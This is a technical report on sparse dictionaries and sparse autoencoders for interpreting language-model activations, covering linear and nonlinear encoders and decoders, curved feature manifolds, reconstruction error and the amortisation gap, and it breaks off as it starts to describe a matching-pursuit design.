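# Nonlinear encoders and decoders in sparse dictionaries, and what they cost in interpretability

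## What a sparse dictionary is and what its linear decoder provides

A sparse dictionary is a large set of learned vectors used to interpret the internal states of a neural network. It approximates each state as a weighted sum of a few of these vectors. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, usually learn the dictionary with a small separate network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE's encoder turns an internal state into a code with few nonzero entries, and its decoder rebuilds the state from that code.

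In the standard SAE, the decoder is a single matrix, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the dictionary's vectors. Some researchers have replaced the encoder, the decoder or both with more flexible functions, such as small neural networks and polynomials. These can fit the internal states more closely, but many uses of a dictionary depend on the decoder being linear.

### Activations and the residual stream

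A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers and puts out another, and the vector at a given point for a given input is the activation there, written x below. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one such vector per token from layer to layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token's vector separately. Both kinds of block add their output to the stream and overwrite nothing, so the state after layer ℓ is a sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out as

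h_ℓ = h₀ + Σₖ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ), for k from 1 to ℓ,

where h₀ is the vector that represents the input token before any layer has acted. The stream does no processing of its own. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and writes back through another. Additive explanations of the stream therefore suit the way later layers take it in.

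### Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

Interpreting individual neurons mostly fails, even though a neuron (one entry of an activation inside an MLP) would be the simplest unit to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

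A widely held explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in small networks trained to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the five most important. As the features became rarer, the network began to store extra ones in shared dimensions, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

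For example, suppose five features are represented by unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane. If only the first feature is present, with size 1, the activation's dot product is 1 with that feature's vector and about 0.31 with each neighbouring vector. Subtracting 0.31 from every dot product and setting negative results to zero removes these false readings. But if the first and third features occur together, each with size 1, their sum points exactly along the second vector and has length about 0.62. No method can tell from the activation whether this pair is present or only a weak second feature. Superposition works only as long as such collisions are rare. Whether it is the main reason that neurons in large models respond to several unrelated things is less certain than the idea's popularity suggests. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, and cite work in which such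 neurons appear even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

Superposition in turn assumes the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a network represents features as directions, so that an activation containing features of sizes a₁, a₂ and so on is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, with a fixed vector v for each feature. The hypothesis requires only the step from features to activation to be linear. The features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input text, as Elhage, Hume and their co-authors note.

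Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature the network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. They list counterexamples to the strong version, such as days of the week that lie on a circle and numbers that lie on a spiral. The next section covers these curved features. The weak version is consistent with all of the counterexamples, but mainly because nobody can refute it. Any counterexample can count as a feature that was not among the "some".

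The answer also depends on how researchers define the feature. In one case from the survey, researchers trained linear probes (classifiers that use only a weighted sum of an activation's entries) on a network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. The probes distinguished black stones from white with 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99 per cent. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Using an SAE means assuming linearity for thousands of features at once, without specifying them in advance.

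### The equations and the training loss

The standard SAE consists of two lines:

z = σ(Wx + b_enc)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix W, adds a bias b_enc, and applies a function σ. In the original design, σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative numbers to zero. The result z is the sparse code. Each entry zᵢ is a latent, and the code usually has many more entries than x. The decoder multiplies z by the matrix D and adds a bias b to give the reconstruction x̂. Column i of D, written dᵢ, is the decoder direction of latent i. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer.

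Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises the sum of the latents' sizes, and λ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. Researchers would rather penalise the number of nonzero latents, but that count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Penalising the sum instead causes two problems. First, halving every latent and doubling every decoder column would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so designers hold each column to length 1. Second, the penalty biases the latents downwards. If x − b is exactly a times one decoder direction, the loss for that latent is (a − z)² + λz. The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, which is below the true size a however long training runs.

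This bias is called shrinkage, and it prompted several changes to σ that leave the decoder as it was. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues use one part of the encoder to determine which latents are on and another to estimate their sizes, and apply the penalty only to the first part. In typical settings, their SAEs need half as many active latents for comparable reconstruction. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate cut-off for each latent. TopK SAEs keep the k largest entries and zero the rest, so they don't need the penalty.

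### How researchers score a dictionary

Five measures recur in the comparisons between designs.

- **Mean squared error (MSE)** is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many activations, up to a choice of scaling.
- **L0** is the average number of nonzero latents per input.
- **Cross-entropy recovery**, which most papers call loss recovered, tests the reconstruction inside the model. Researchers run the language model with x̂ in place of x and record its next-token prediction loss H*. They compare this with the ordinary loss H_orig and with the loss H₀ after setting the activation to zero. The score is (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀).
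- **Automated interpretability** scores come from a language model that writes a description of a latent from examples that activate it, then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate it. The score is the accuracy of those predictions.
- **Sparse probing** starts from a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment. Researchers pick the k latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples and train a linear probe on those alone. High accuracy at k = 1 means that one latent tracks the concept well.

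Cross-entropy recovery makes reconstructions look better than they are, because it compares them with zeroing the activation, which does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well. If the ordinary loss is 3, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.5 and the loss with a zeroed activation is 13, the score is 0.95, even though a rise of 0.5 is a serious drop in a language model's predictive quality.

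A dictionary can score perfectly on both MSE and L0 and still explain nothing. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, gives the example of an infinitely wide SAE that uses one latent per input, which could in theory reconstruct everything. With a nonlinear decoder, a single latent is enough for any finite set of activations. If the latent takes a different value on each activation, a sufficiently flexible curve can pass through them all, giving zero error at an L0 of 1. A better trade-off between error and sparsity is therefore weaker evidence for a nonlinear decoder than for a linear one.

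Even among SAEs with linear decoders, better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably bring better results on practical tasks, as Karvonen and colleagues found across more than 200 SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, had slightly worse reconstruction at a given sparsity but were much better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents.

Small differences in interpretability scores also call for caution. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench tests five times on one fixed SAE, changing only the random seed. He calculated that a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least 0.016 for automated interpretability, or 0.035 for sparse probing at k = 1. Using 113 datasets instead of 5 lowered the sparse probing threshold to 0.004. When he then trained close variants of one architecture,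 only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished them. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, which a flexible decoder can most easily improve without becoming easier to understand.

### Three properties of a linear decoder

Written out by columns, the decoder equation becomes

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

and three useful facts follow from it.

A linear decoder splits the reconstruction exactly into one term per latent. Latent i contributes zᵢdᵢ regardless of the other latents' values. Setting it to zero removes only that vector, and removing several latents gives the same result in any order. If the decoder also had an interaction term z₁z₂q, where q is another vector, then at z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 3 it would add 6q, which belongs to neither latent alone. Deleting either latent would remove 6q, so adding the two separate effects would count it twice, while deleting both latents would remove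 it only once. Even with a linear decoder, the split covers only the reconstruction x̂. It leaves out the error x − x̂, which may well contain information the language model uses.

**Each latent has one fixed direction.** A unit increase in zᵢ moves the reconstruction by dᵢ on every input and from every starting value. A researcher can therefore study the direction once, compare it with other directions by the angle between them, and add it to an activation to steer the model's behaviour. Some tests also depend on fixed directions. On synthetic data with known features, Chanin scores a dictionary by matching its decoder columns to the true directions, and a nonlinear decoder may have no columns to match. If each latent instead contributes its own curve gᵢ(zᵢ), the reconstruction still splits exactly into one term per latent, but the direction in which a latent moves it changes with the latent's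 size.

**The sum keeps its form through any later linear map.** For a matrix M,

Mx̂ = Mb + z₁(Md₁) + z₂(Md₂) + … + zₘ(Mdₘ).

The coefficients stay the same, and each direction dᵢ becomes another fixed direction, Mdᵢ, which depends only on the weights. This matters in a transformer because blocks read the residual stream through linear maps. If M is the matrix that turns the final state into a score for every possible next token, Mdᵢ lists how much latent i raises or lowers each score, and a researcher can compute the list before running the model on any text. Elhage and colleagues use the same algebra to compute virtual weights. They multiply one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights, which shows how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote, even with many layers in between.

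This algebra has limits. Transformers normalise the stream before each block reads it, dividing the whole vector by a number that depends on the input. For any one input, as Barez and colleagues explain, this rescales all contributions by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same but their absolute sizes vary from input to input. The algebra holds only up to the next nonlinear step, such as the ReLU inside an MLP or the attention pattern. A large virtual weight can also join two latents that never occur together in real text, in which case it has no function.

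A decoder with random columns has all three properties, so they don't depend on the dictionary being right. They let researchers state precisely what a latent contributes and check that statement against the model, but they don't show that the model uses the latent. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

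### Four combinations of encoder and decoder

An SAE encoder is never strictly linear, because it contains σ. Without a threshold, nearly every latent would be nonzero on nearly every input, and the code would include all the false readings from the five-vector example. This report therefore calls an encoder one-layer if it applies one matrix and then a thresholding function, and nonlinear only if it does more computation than that. ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders are one-layer. The gated encoder is too, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that, with the weight sharing they use, it reduces to one matrix followed by a JumpReLU threshold. A nonlinear encoder may have hidden layers, or it may search for the code step by step, as in matching pursuit, which picks one dictionary direction at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next.

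| | Linear decoder: x̂ = Dz + b | Nonlinear decoder: x̂ = g(z) |
|---|---|---|
| **One-layer encoder** | The standard SAE and its ReLU, gated, JumpReLU and TopK variants | One matrix and a threshold find the latents; a latent's effect can depend on its own size or on other latents |
| **Nonlinear encoder** | Hidden layers or a search find the latents; the reconstruction is still a sum of fixed directions | Both the finding of latents and their effects can take any form |

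Changing the encoder does not affect the three properties, because they concern only the step from z to x̂. But an encoder that uses hidden layers or a search makes it harder to explain why a latent is active. In a one-layer encoder, the value of latent i before the threshold is a weighted sum of the entries of x, so a researcher can trace it back to the blocks that added to the residual stream. With hidden layers or a search, the value is no longer such a sum. These encoders may also find features that the model itself cannot access, a concern that led Bricken and colleagues to prefer a simple encoder.

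Replacing the linear decoder can weaken or remove its three properties, depending on the replacement. A decoder that applies a separate curve to each feature still splits its output exactly into one contribution per feature, but a decoder with interaction terms does not. Each design can therefore be assessed by which of the three properties it loses and what it gains in return.

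## How a linear dictionary represents a curved feature

A curved feature, which some papers call a feature manifold, is a property that a model represents along a curve or surface, so no single direction captures it. A linear dictionary can still represent such a feature, because several fixed directions can combine to reach every point on the curve. To do this, the dictionary needs more latents, uses more active latents per input, or leaves some error. A nonlinear decoder can at most avoid these extra latents and this error, which are easy to calculate exactly in simple cases.

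### A circle

Suppose a feature takes values at angles θ spread evenly around a circle, so that x = (cos θ, sin θ). The dictionary has n evenly spaced directions of length 1, and only one latent may be active. The best latent is the one whose direction is nearest to x. If the angle between them is t, the best size for the latent is cos t, and the leftover error has length |sin t|. Since t is at most π/n, the mean squared error is the average of sin² t between −π/n and π/n:

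MSE = 1/2 − (n/4π)·sin(2π/n)

This gives an error of about 0.18 for 4 directions, 0.050 for 8 and 0.0057 for 24. The circle's total variance is 1, so these errors are also the fractions of variance left unexplained. For large n, doubling the number of directions cuts the error to about a quarter.

With two active latents, the error is zero as long as n is at least 3, because every point on the circle lies between two neighbouring directions and is a weighted sum of them with no negative weights. For example, with four directions along the axes, the point at 30 degrees is 0.87d₁ + 0.5d₂. A nonlinear decoder of the form g(z) = (cos z, sin z) would need only one latent, so it would use one fewer active latent per input and at least two fewer dictionary entries.

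Even this saving in active latents disappears if the feature varies in strength. The activation is then r(cos θ, sin θ), which fills a plane as r and θ vary. Two linear latents can reconstruct that plane exactly, and a nonlinear decoder also needs two numbers, r and θ.

### A curve that fills six dimensions

Nonlinear decoders have more to gain when a curve bends through many dimensions. Take

x(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)/√3

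Every point on this curve is also at distance 1 from the origin, and θ alone still determines the position on it. But the six entries are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1/6, so every direction captures one sixth of the variance. Any two linear dimensions capture only a third of it, whereas for the circle they capture all of it.

An exact linear code for this curve needs six active latents at all but finitely many points. A nonlinear decoder needs one, or two if the strength varies. The curve's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and its embedding dimension is the number of linear dimensions it occupies. For exact reconstruction at a fixed strength, a nonlinear decoder can reduce the number of active latents by at most the embedding dimension minus the intrinsic dimension. This difference is one for the circle and five for this curve.

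Approximate reconstruction is much easier. If the directions point to evenly spaced points on the curve and one latent is active, the error is about 0.53 for 4 directions, 0.20 for 8 and 0.026 for 24. With two neighbouring latents active, the error falls to 0.051 for 8 directions and below 0.001 for 24. A linear dictionary can therefore come very close to the curve with two active latents, but it uses 24 entries for a single quantity, and no entry represents the quantity itself.

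### Curved features in language models

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a close real counterpart to the six-dimensional curve. The paper studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. The researchers averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions held 95 per cent of their variance.

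A linear probe could predict the count from the residual stream with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.985, even though the model stores the count along a curve. A good linear readout therefore doesn't imply that a quantity is stored along a line. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a curve that ripples through a few dimensions is a compromise. A separate dimension for every count would take up too much room, while a single dimension would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart.

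The model also uses this six-dimensional subspace. Removing it mainly damaged predictions where the next token was a line break. When the researchers replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, only within the subspace, the model changed its prediction of whether a line break came next.

Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, with 10 million latents. Ten of those latents covered the curve, each active over a range of counts, with two or three active at a time. Together, these ten latents reproduced the 150 averages closely, with slight kinks near their own directions. But the linear dictionary described the curve in ten overlapping pieces, each with separate interactions. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax".

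The exact shape of such curves is less certain than their existence. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares the character-count curve in layer 5 of a language model with an ideal helix. The helix explained 69 per cent of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18 per cent when the range extended to 300.

Other concepts show similar shapes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B template sentences in which only one quantity changed. At layer 19, the activations for days of the week lay on a circle, those for years on a helix and those for colours on a bowl-shaped surface. The researchers then moved the activation for one prompt in small steps from the average for one value towards the average for the next. The probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly.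 This is good evidence that the model uses position in these regions, but weaker evidence that it relies on the curve itself, because the path between neighbouring averages was straight.

### How many latents a curve can absorb

If an SAE can always lower its loss by adding another latent for a common curved feature, it may use its latents on that feature and miss rarer ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) examined this risk in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They first trained ReLU SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle, with the usual penalty on the sum of the latents' activations. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents covered the circle with progressively narrower arcs, an arrangement called tiling, and the total loss fell slightly each time.

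Adding latents can lower the loss even though two active latents already reconstruct the circle exactly, because it lowers the penalty. With n evenly spaced directions and an exact code that uses two neighbouring latents, the sum of the latents' sizes averages tan(π/n)/(π/n), which is 1.27 for 4 directions, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. The minimum is 1, which is why the gain runs out after a few dozen latents.

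Michaud and colleagues then treated the training of a whole SAE as a problem of dividing N latents among features. They assumed that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and n latents reduce the loss on a feature to n^−β. The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

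- If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N.
- If α is larger than β, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of latents that find new features shrinks towards zero.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about five times as many features. In a simulation where β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, even though only the most common feature was curved.

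It is unknown whether real SAEs behave like this, and the estimates of the two exponents are uncertain. Michaud and colleagues measured β at about 0.05 for hollow spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions, which could absorb at least 10,000 latents. To estimate α, they used Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The latents' frequencies fell off with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative.

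Their most reassuring result came from features whose strength varied, with distances from the origin between 0.5 and 2. The SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per embedding dimension, one for the positive direction and one for the negative. This plateau probably reflects what a one-layer encoder can select, as well as the shape of the feature. To fire only on a narrow arc, a ReLU latent needs a high threshold, but a threshold high enough to do this for strong examples excludes weak ones. With no threshold, each latent fires on half the plane, and four latents reconstruct the plane exactly.

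Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of dense tiling in Gemma Scope. If latents are densely packed, neighbouring decoder directions should nearly coincide. For 24 directions evenly spaced on a circle, the cosine between neighbours is 0.97. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had neighbours that close. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 such latents, but in the one SAE the researchers inspected, the close neighbour of each one never fired. Heavy tiling of simple curves therefore seems unlikely in these SAEs. The researchers don't know whether the same holds for curves that ripple through many dimensions, like the one for character counts.

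### How trained dictionaries divide up curves

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curved feature. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents, no larger than the embedding dimension, reconstructs every point. In shattering, different points activate almost entirely different latents. In dilution, many latents with overlapping ranges together reconstruct the feature, and no small group can do so alone.

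They tested the distinction on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active. For each shape, they selected a few latents, discarded the rest of the code and measured how much of the shape's true contribution remained. This score peaked at around 4 active latents. With fewer, the SAEs shattered the shapes, and with more, they diluted them. Most of the shapes occupy two to four dimensions, so reconstructing four of them exactly would take roughly ten active latents, which makes the peak a compromise.

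Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in real activations. They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and analysed those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. As they added latents to the selected group, the reconstruction of each concept kept improving well after the number of latents had passed the concept's embedding dimension. When the concept was years, most SAEs had some latents that tracked the decade and others that tracked the last digit and fired every ten years. Goodfire, the company where much of the team is based, gives an example from temperature in its summary of the work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* One latent, labelled as being about cold weather, fires at one end of the curve, and another, labelled as being about extreme heat, fires at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the latents belong to the same scale.

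The decoder directions also don't show which latents belong together. When four latents represent a circle, neighbouring ones have directions at right angles, as latents for unrelated features might. Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping latents for colours, days and temperature. The angle between decoder directions failed to separate the three concepts, but statistics on which latents fire together, or avoid firing together, separated them well. Using such statistics on a whole SAE, they recovered known concepts and found a new one, the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Some analysis of curves is therefore possible after training a linear dictionary, without changing the decoder. Bhalla and colleagues regard this as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

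### What the unexplained error shows

If a linear dictionary fails to capture curved features, they may show up in its reconstruction error, x − x̂. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) ran published SAEs on about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and fitted the best linear map from x to the error. The part that the map predicts is the linear error, and the remainder is the nonlinear error.

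The linear map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. Missing features would produce such a result. If the dictionary has no latent for a feature with direction v, the error contains that feature's contribution, which a linear map can recover from x as long as other features interfere little. The linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, but in the middle layers the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across SAEs of very different sizes with the same L0.

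This constant remainder is not a reliable sign of curved features, as the circle shows. If an SAE misses a circular feature completely, the error contains the point (cos θ, sin θ) in the feature's plane. A linear map can copy that point from x, so the whole curved feature counts as linear error.

The opposite case is just as misleading. With n directions and one active latent, the best linear prediction of the error is x multiplied by the mean squared error, and the fraction of the error's variance it explains is exactly equal to the mean squared error. For 8 directions, 5 per cent of the error is linear and 95 per cent is nonlinear. If the strength also varies, the data fill a flat disc and are no longer curved, but the percentages stay the same. The nonlinear error comes from the abrupt switch between latents, and it appears whenever the code has too few active latents for the dimensions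 it must cover.

Engels and colleagues attribute most of the nonlinear error to the SAE. They suggest that it comes mainly from mistakes in the SAE's existing latents, while dense or curved parts of the activation fall mostly into the linear error. To test their method, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations and added random noise to either the input or the output of the SAE. The nonlinear error, which is their estimate of the error the SAE introduces, had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise and 0.14 with the input noise. The test supports the method for random noise, but it included no curved features.

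They also tried to reduce the nonlinear error with better inference. They kept each decoder fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a step-by-step search for a good sparse code, with the same number of active latents. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. So at a fixed sparsity, a poor encoder doesn't seem to be the main source of the nonlinear error. The remaining explanations are badly placed decoder directions, too few active latents, or structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot express. The last would require a nonlinear decoder, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the three. A higher L0 lowered the nonlinear error, which is consistent with too few active latents but also with curved features, since extra active latents help with both.

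A better dictionary can have a larger nonlinear share in its error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on clinical text with general-purpose SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs had a smaller error, but a larger share of it was nonlinear because they had learned much of the linear structure that the general-purpose SAEs missed.

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) tests the effect of curvature more directly, by training SAEs on 150 artificial shapes whose intrinsic dimension and curvature could be set separately. Intrinsic dimension determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature determined how much error remained at the largest size. The two curves above behave similarly. With one active latent, the error on both falls as 1/n² for large n because both have a single coordinate. The six-dimensional curve has over four times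 the circle's error because it is 2.2 times as long.

Zaher and colleagues also compared 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The geometry of a layer's activations predicted how much a larger dictionary helped at that layer, and was a better predictor than depth alone. This is a correlation across layers, and most of the estimated trends rest on two dictionary sizes because only two were available at every layer. The result suggests that geometry limits linear dictionaries in real models, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining error a nonlinear decoder would remove.

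## Nonlinear encoders with a linear decoder

A dictionary's error can come from its encoder as well as from curvature. Even if every decoder direction is correct, the encoder can activate the wrong latents or activate the right ones by the wrong amount. Several designs address this by adding computation to the encoder while keeping the linear decoder x̂ = Dz + b.

For a fixed dictionary, the best code with at most k active latents is the z that minimises ‖x − b − Dz‖². Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. An SAE instead learns one encoder and applies it to every input, so a single training run replaces a separate search for each input. Statisticians call this amortised inference. The amortisation gap is how much worse the encoder's code is than the best sparse code for the same input.

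### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows why one matrix and a threshold are not always enough for an encoder. Three unit vectors d₁, d₂ and d₃ lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and there is no bias. They sum to zero, and the dot product of any two is −1/2. Codes must be non-negative with at most two nonzero entries. The three directions divide the plane into three sectors, and a point inside a sector is a positive combination of the two directions at its edges and of no other allowed pair. Each activation therefore has exactly one allowed code that reconstructs it without error.

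Suppose a one-layer encoder computes latent 1 as ReLU(w·x + c). For x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ with both sizes positive, the correct value is a₁, so

a₁(w·d₁) + a₂(w·d₂) + c = a₁

for all positive a₁ and a₂. This requires w·d₁ = 1, w·d₂ = 0 and c = 0. The same argument for points between d₁ and d₃ requires w·d₃ = 0. But the only vector in the plane that is orthogonal to both d₂ and d₃ is zero, and zero can't have a dot product of 1 with d₁. No one-layer encoder can therefore get every code right. The argument uses only the fact that an active latent passes on its weighted sum unchanged, so it covers JumpReLU and TopK encoders as well as ReLU.

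The errors are substantial. If the encoder uses the decoder directions as its rows, the input d₁ gives the correct code (1, 0, 0), but d₁ + d₂ gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0), and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. Doubling the rows would correct this pair but make any feature that appears alone twice as large as it should be. When a₁ is less than half of a₂, the dot product d₁·x is negative, so the ReLU encoder misses latent 1 completely.

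A TopK encoder with k = 2 and the same rows always activates the right pair, because in the sector between d₁ and d₂ both of their dot products with x are larger than that of d₃. But it still gets the sizes wrong, giving a₁ − a₂/2 and a₂ − a₁/2 instead of a₁ and a₂. Once the pair is known, solving two linear equations in two unknowns gives both sizes exactly. In this example, choosing the latents is easier than computing their sizes, which one matrix fails to do.

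*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the geometry behind this difference. The inputs that activate a ReLU or JumpReLU latent fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Those that activate a TopK latent fill a union of pointed, flat-sided regions, because the latent is active only when its pre-activation is among the k largest. In the example, latent 1 should be active over 240 degrees of the plane. A half-plane through the origin covers 180 degrees, whereas the TopK region covers exactly 240.

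Hindupur and colleagues conclude that each encoder builds in an assumption about the data. ReLU and JumpReLU suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and all occupy the same number of dimensions, since it activates the same number of latents on every input. They designed another encoder, SpaDE, for concepts that break both assumptions, and in their experiments it found concepts that the other SAEs missed. Two dictionaries with similar error and sparsity can therefore contain different concepts just because their encoders differ.

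### The amortisation-gap theorem

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a general version of this failure. Their theorem has three conditions:

- There are N features, and any code with at most K nonzero entries can occur, where K is at least 2.
- A linear map turns each code into an activation with M dimensions, where K log(N/K) ≤ M < N.
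- The map satisfies the restricted isometry property, meaning that it roughly preserves the length of every sparse code, so different sparse codes give different activations.

Under these conditions, an SAE with a one-layer encoder must have a nonzero amortisation gap. The second and third conditions come from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. When they hold, the activation determines the code, so the encoder is responsible for the failure to recover it.

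The proof uses N codes, each with a different single nonzero entry. For code i, a perfect encoder must produce the right value at latent i before the threshold, and zero or less at every other latent. The sum of codes i and j has two nonzero entries, so it is also a valid code. Because the encoder is linear before the threshold, its values for the two codes also add. Latent i must have the same value for the sum as for code i alone, so code j must contribute exactly zero to it. The same holds for every pair, so the N by N table of these values is nonzero on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, which gives it rank N. But every value in the table is computed from an activation with M dimensions, so the rank is at most M, which is smaller than N.

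The three directions in a plane satisfy all of these conditions except the isometry property. If negative entries were allowed, −d₃ and d₁ + d₂ would be two codes for the same point, but non-negativity makes the code unique in this example. The proof uses only positive entries, so it also covers the non-negative codes that SAEs normally produce.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It guarantees that the encoder gets at least one sparse code wrong, but it doesn't give the size of the error or how often it occurs. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the theorem is compatible with earlier proofs that one-layer encoders identify the active latents with high probability. Those proofs assume random codes and an encoder that starts close to the true dictionary. Experiments are needed to determine how much the gap matters for real activations.

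A related calculation suggests that it could matter a good deal. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider a million concepts with 100 active at once. Nonlinear methods can recover them from about 920 dimensions, but a linear readout that allows a small error needs about 20,000. Both figures leave out constant factors, and the second describes a readout without a threshold, so they don't apply directly to SAEs. Still, an activation with 4,096 dimensions lies between the two, so a model could store features as directions in it even though no linear probe could read all of them reliably.

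### Four ways to compute a better code

**A hidden layer.** The simplest change is to put one or more hidden layers between x and z and train the encoder as before. In the example, six hidden units are enough for a perfect encoder. With pᵢ = dᵢ·x, the correct first latent is

z₁ = ReLU(p₁ + |p₂ − p₃|/3),

and the other two follow the same pattern. For x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂, p₁ is a₁ − a₂/2 and the second term is a₂/2, so their sum is a₁. Two hidden units, ReLU(p₂ − p₃) and ReLU(p₃ − p₂), add up to the absolute value. The remaining four do the same for the other two pairs, and p₁ is itself a weighted sum of the differences.

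**Inference-time optimisation.** A researcher can also keep the decoder of a trained SAE, discard its encoder and solve for z separately on each input. One standard method starts from z = 0 and repeats the update

z ← ReLU(z + η(Dᵀ(x − b − Dz) − λ)),

where η is a step size and λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. The inner bracket x − b − Dz is the part of the activation that the current code leaves unexplained. The first update is just a one-layer encoder whose rows are the decoder directions. The later updates correct it for the overlap between directions. In the example, with x = d₁ + d₂, a step size of 1 and no penalty, the first two latents go from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and converge on 1.

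This method is called ISTA, and FISTA is a faster version. By O'Neill and colleagues' operation counts, each iteration takes about as much computation as running the whole SAE once, so a search with 100 iterations takes roughly a hundred times as much. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) credits Google DeepMind's interpretability team with the first use of such a search on frozen SAE dictionaries, in 2024. That team used gradient pursuit, which Engels and colleagues later used to study SAE error.

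A search with a fixed number of updates is also a deep network that uses the same weights in every layer. It therefore differs from the hidden-layer encoder mainly in depth and in whether training sets the weights freely.

**Full sparse coding** also runs the search during training, alternating between finding codes for the current dictionary and adjusting the dictionary to fit those codes. This removes the influence of the one-layer encoder, which still shapes the decoder directions in inference-time optimisation.

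**Matching pursuit.** Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built a greedy search into the encoder and trained the dictionary through it. Their design, MP-SAE, works as follows:

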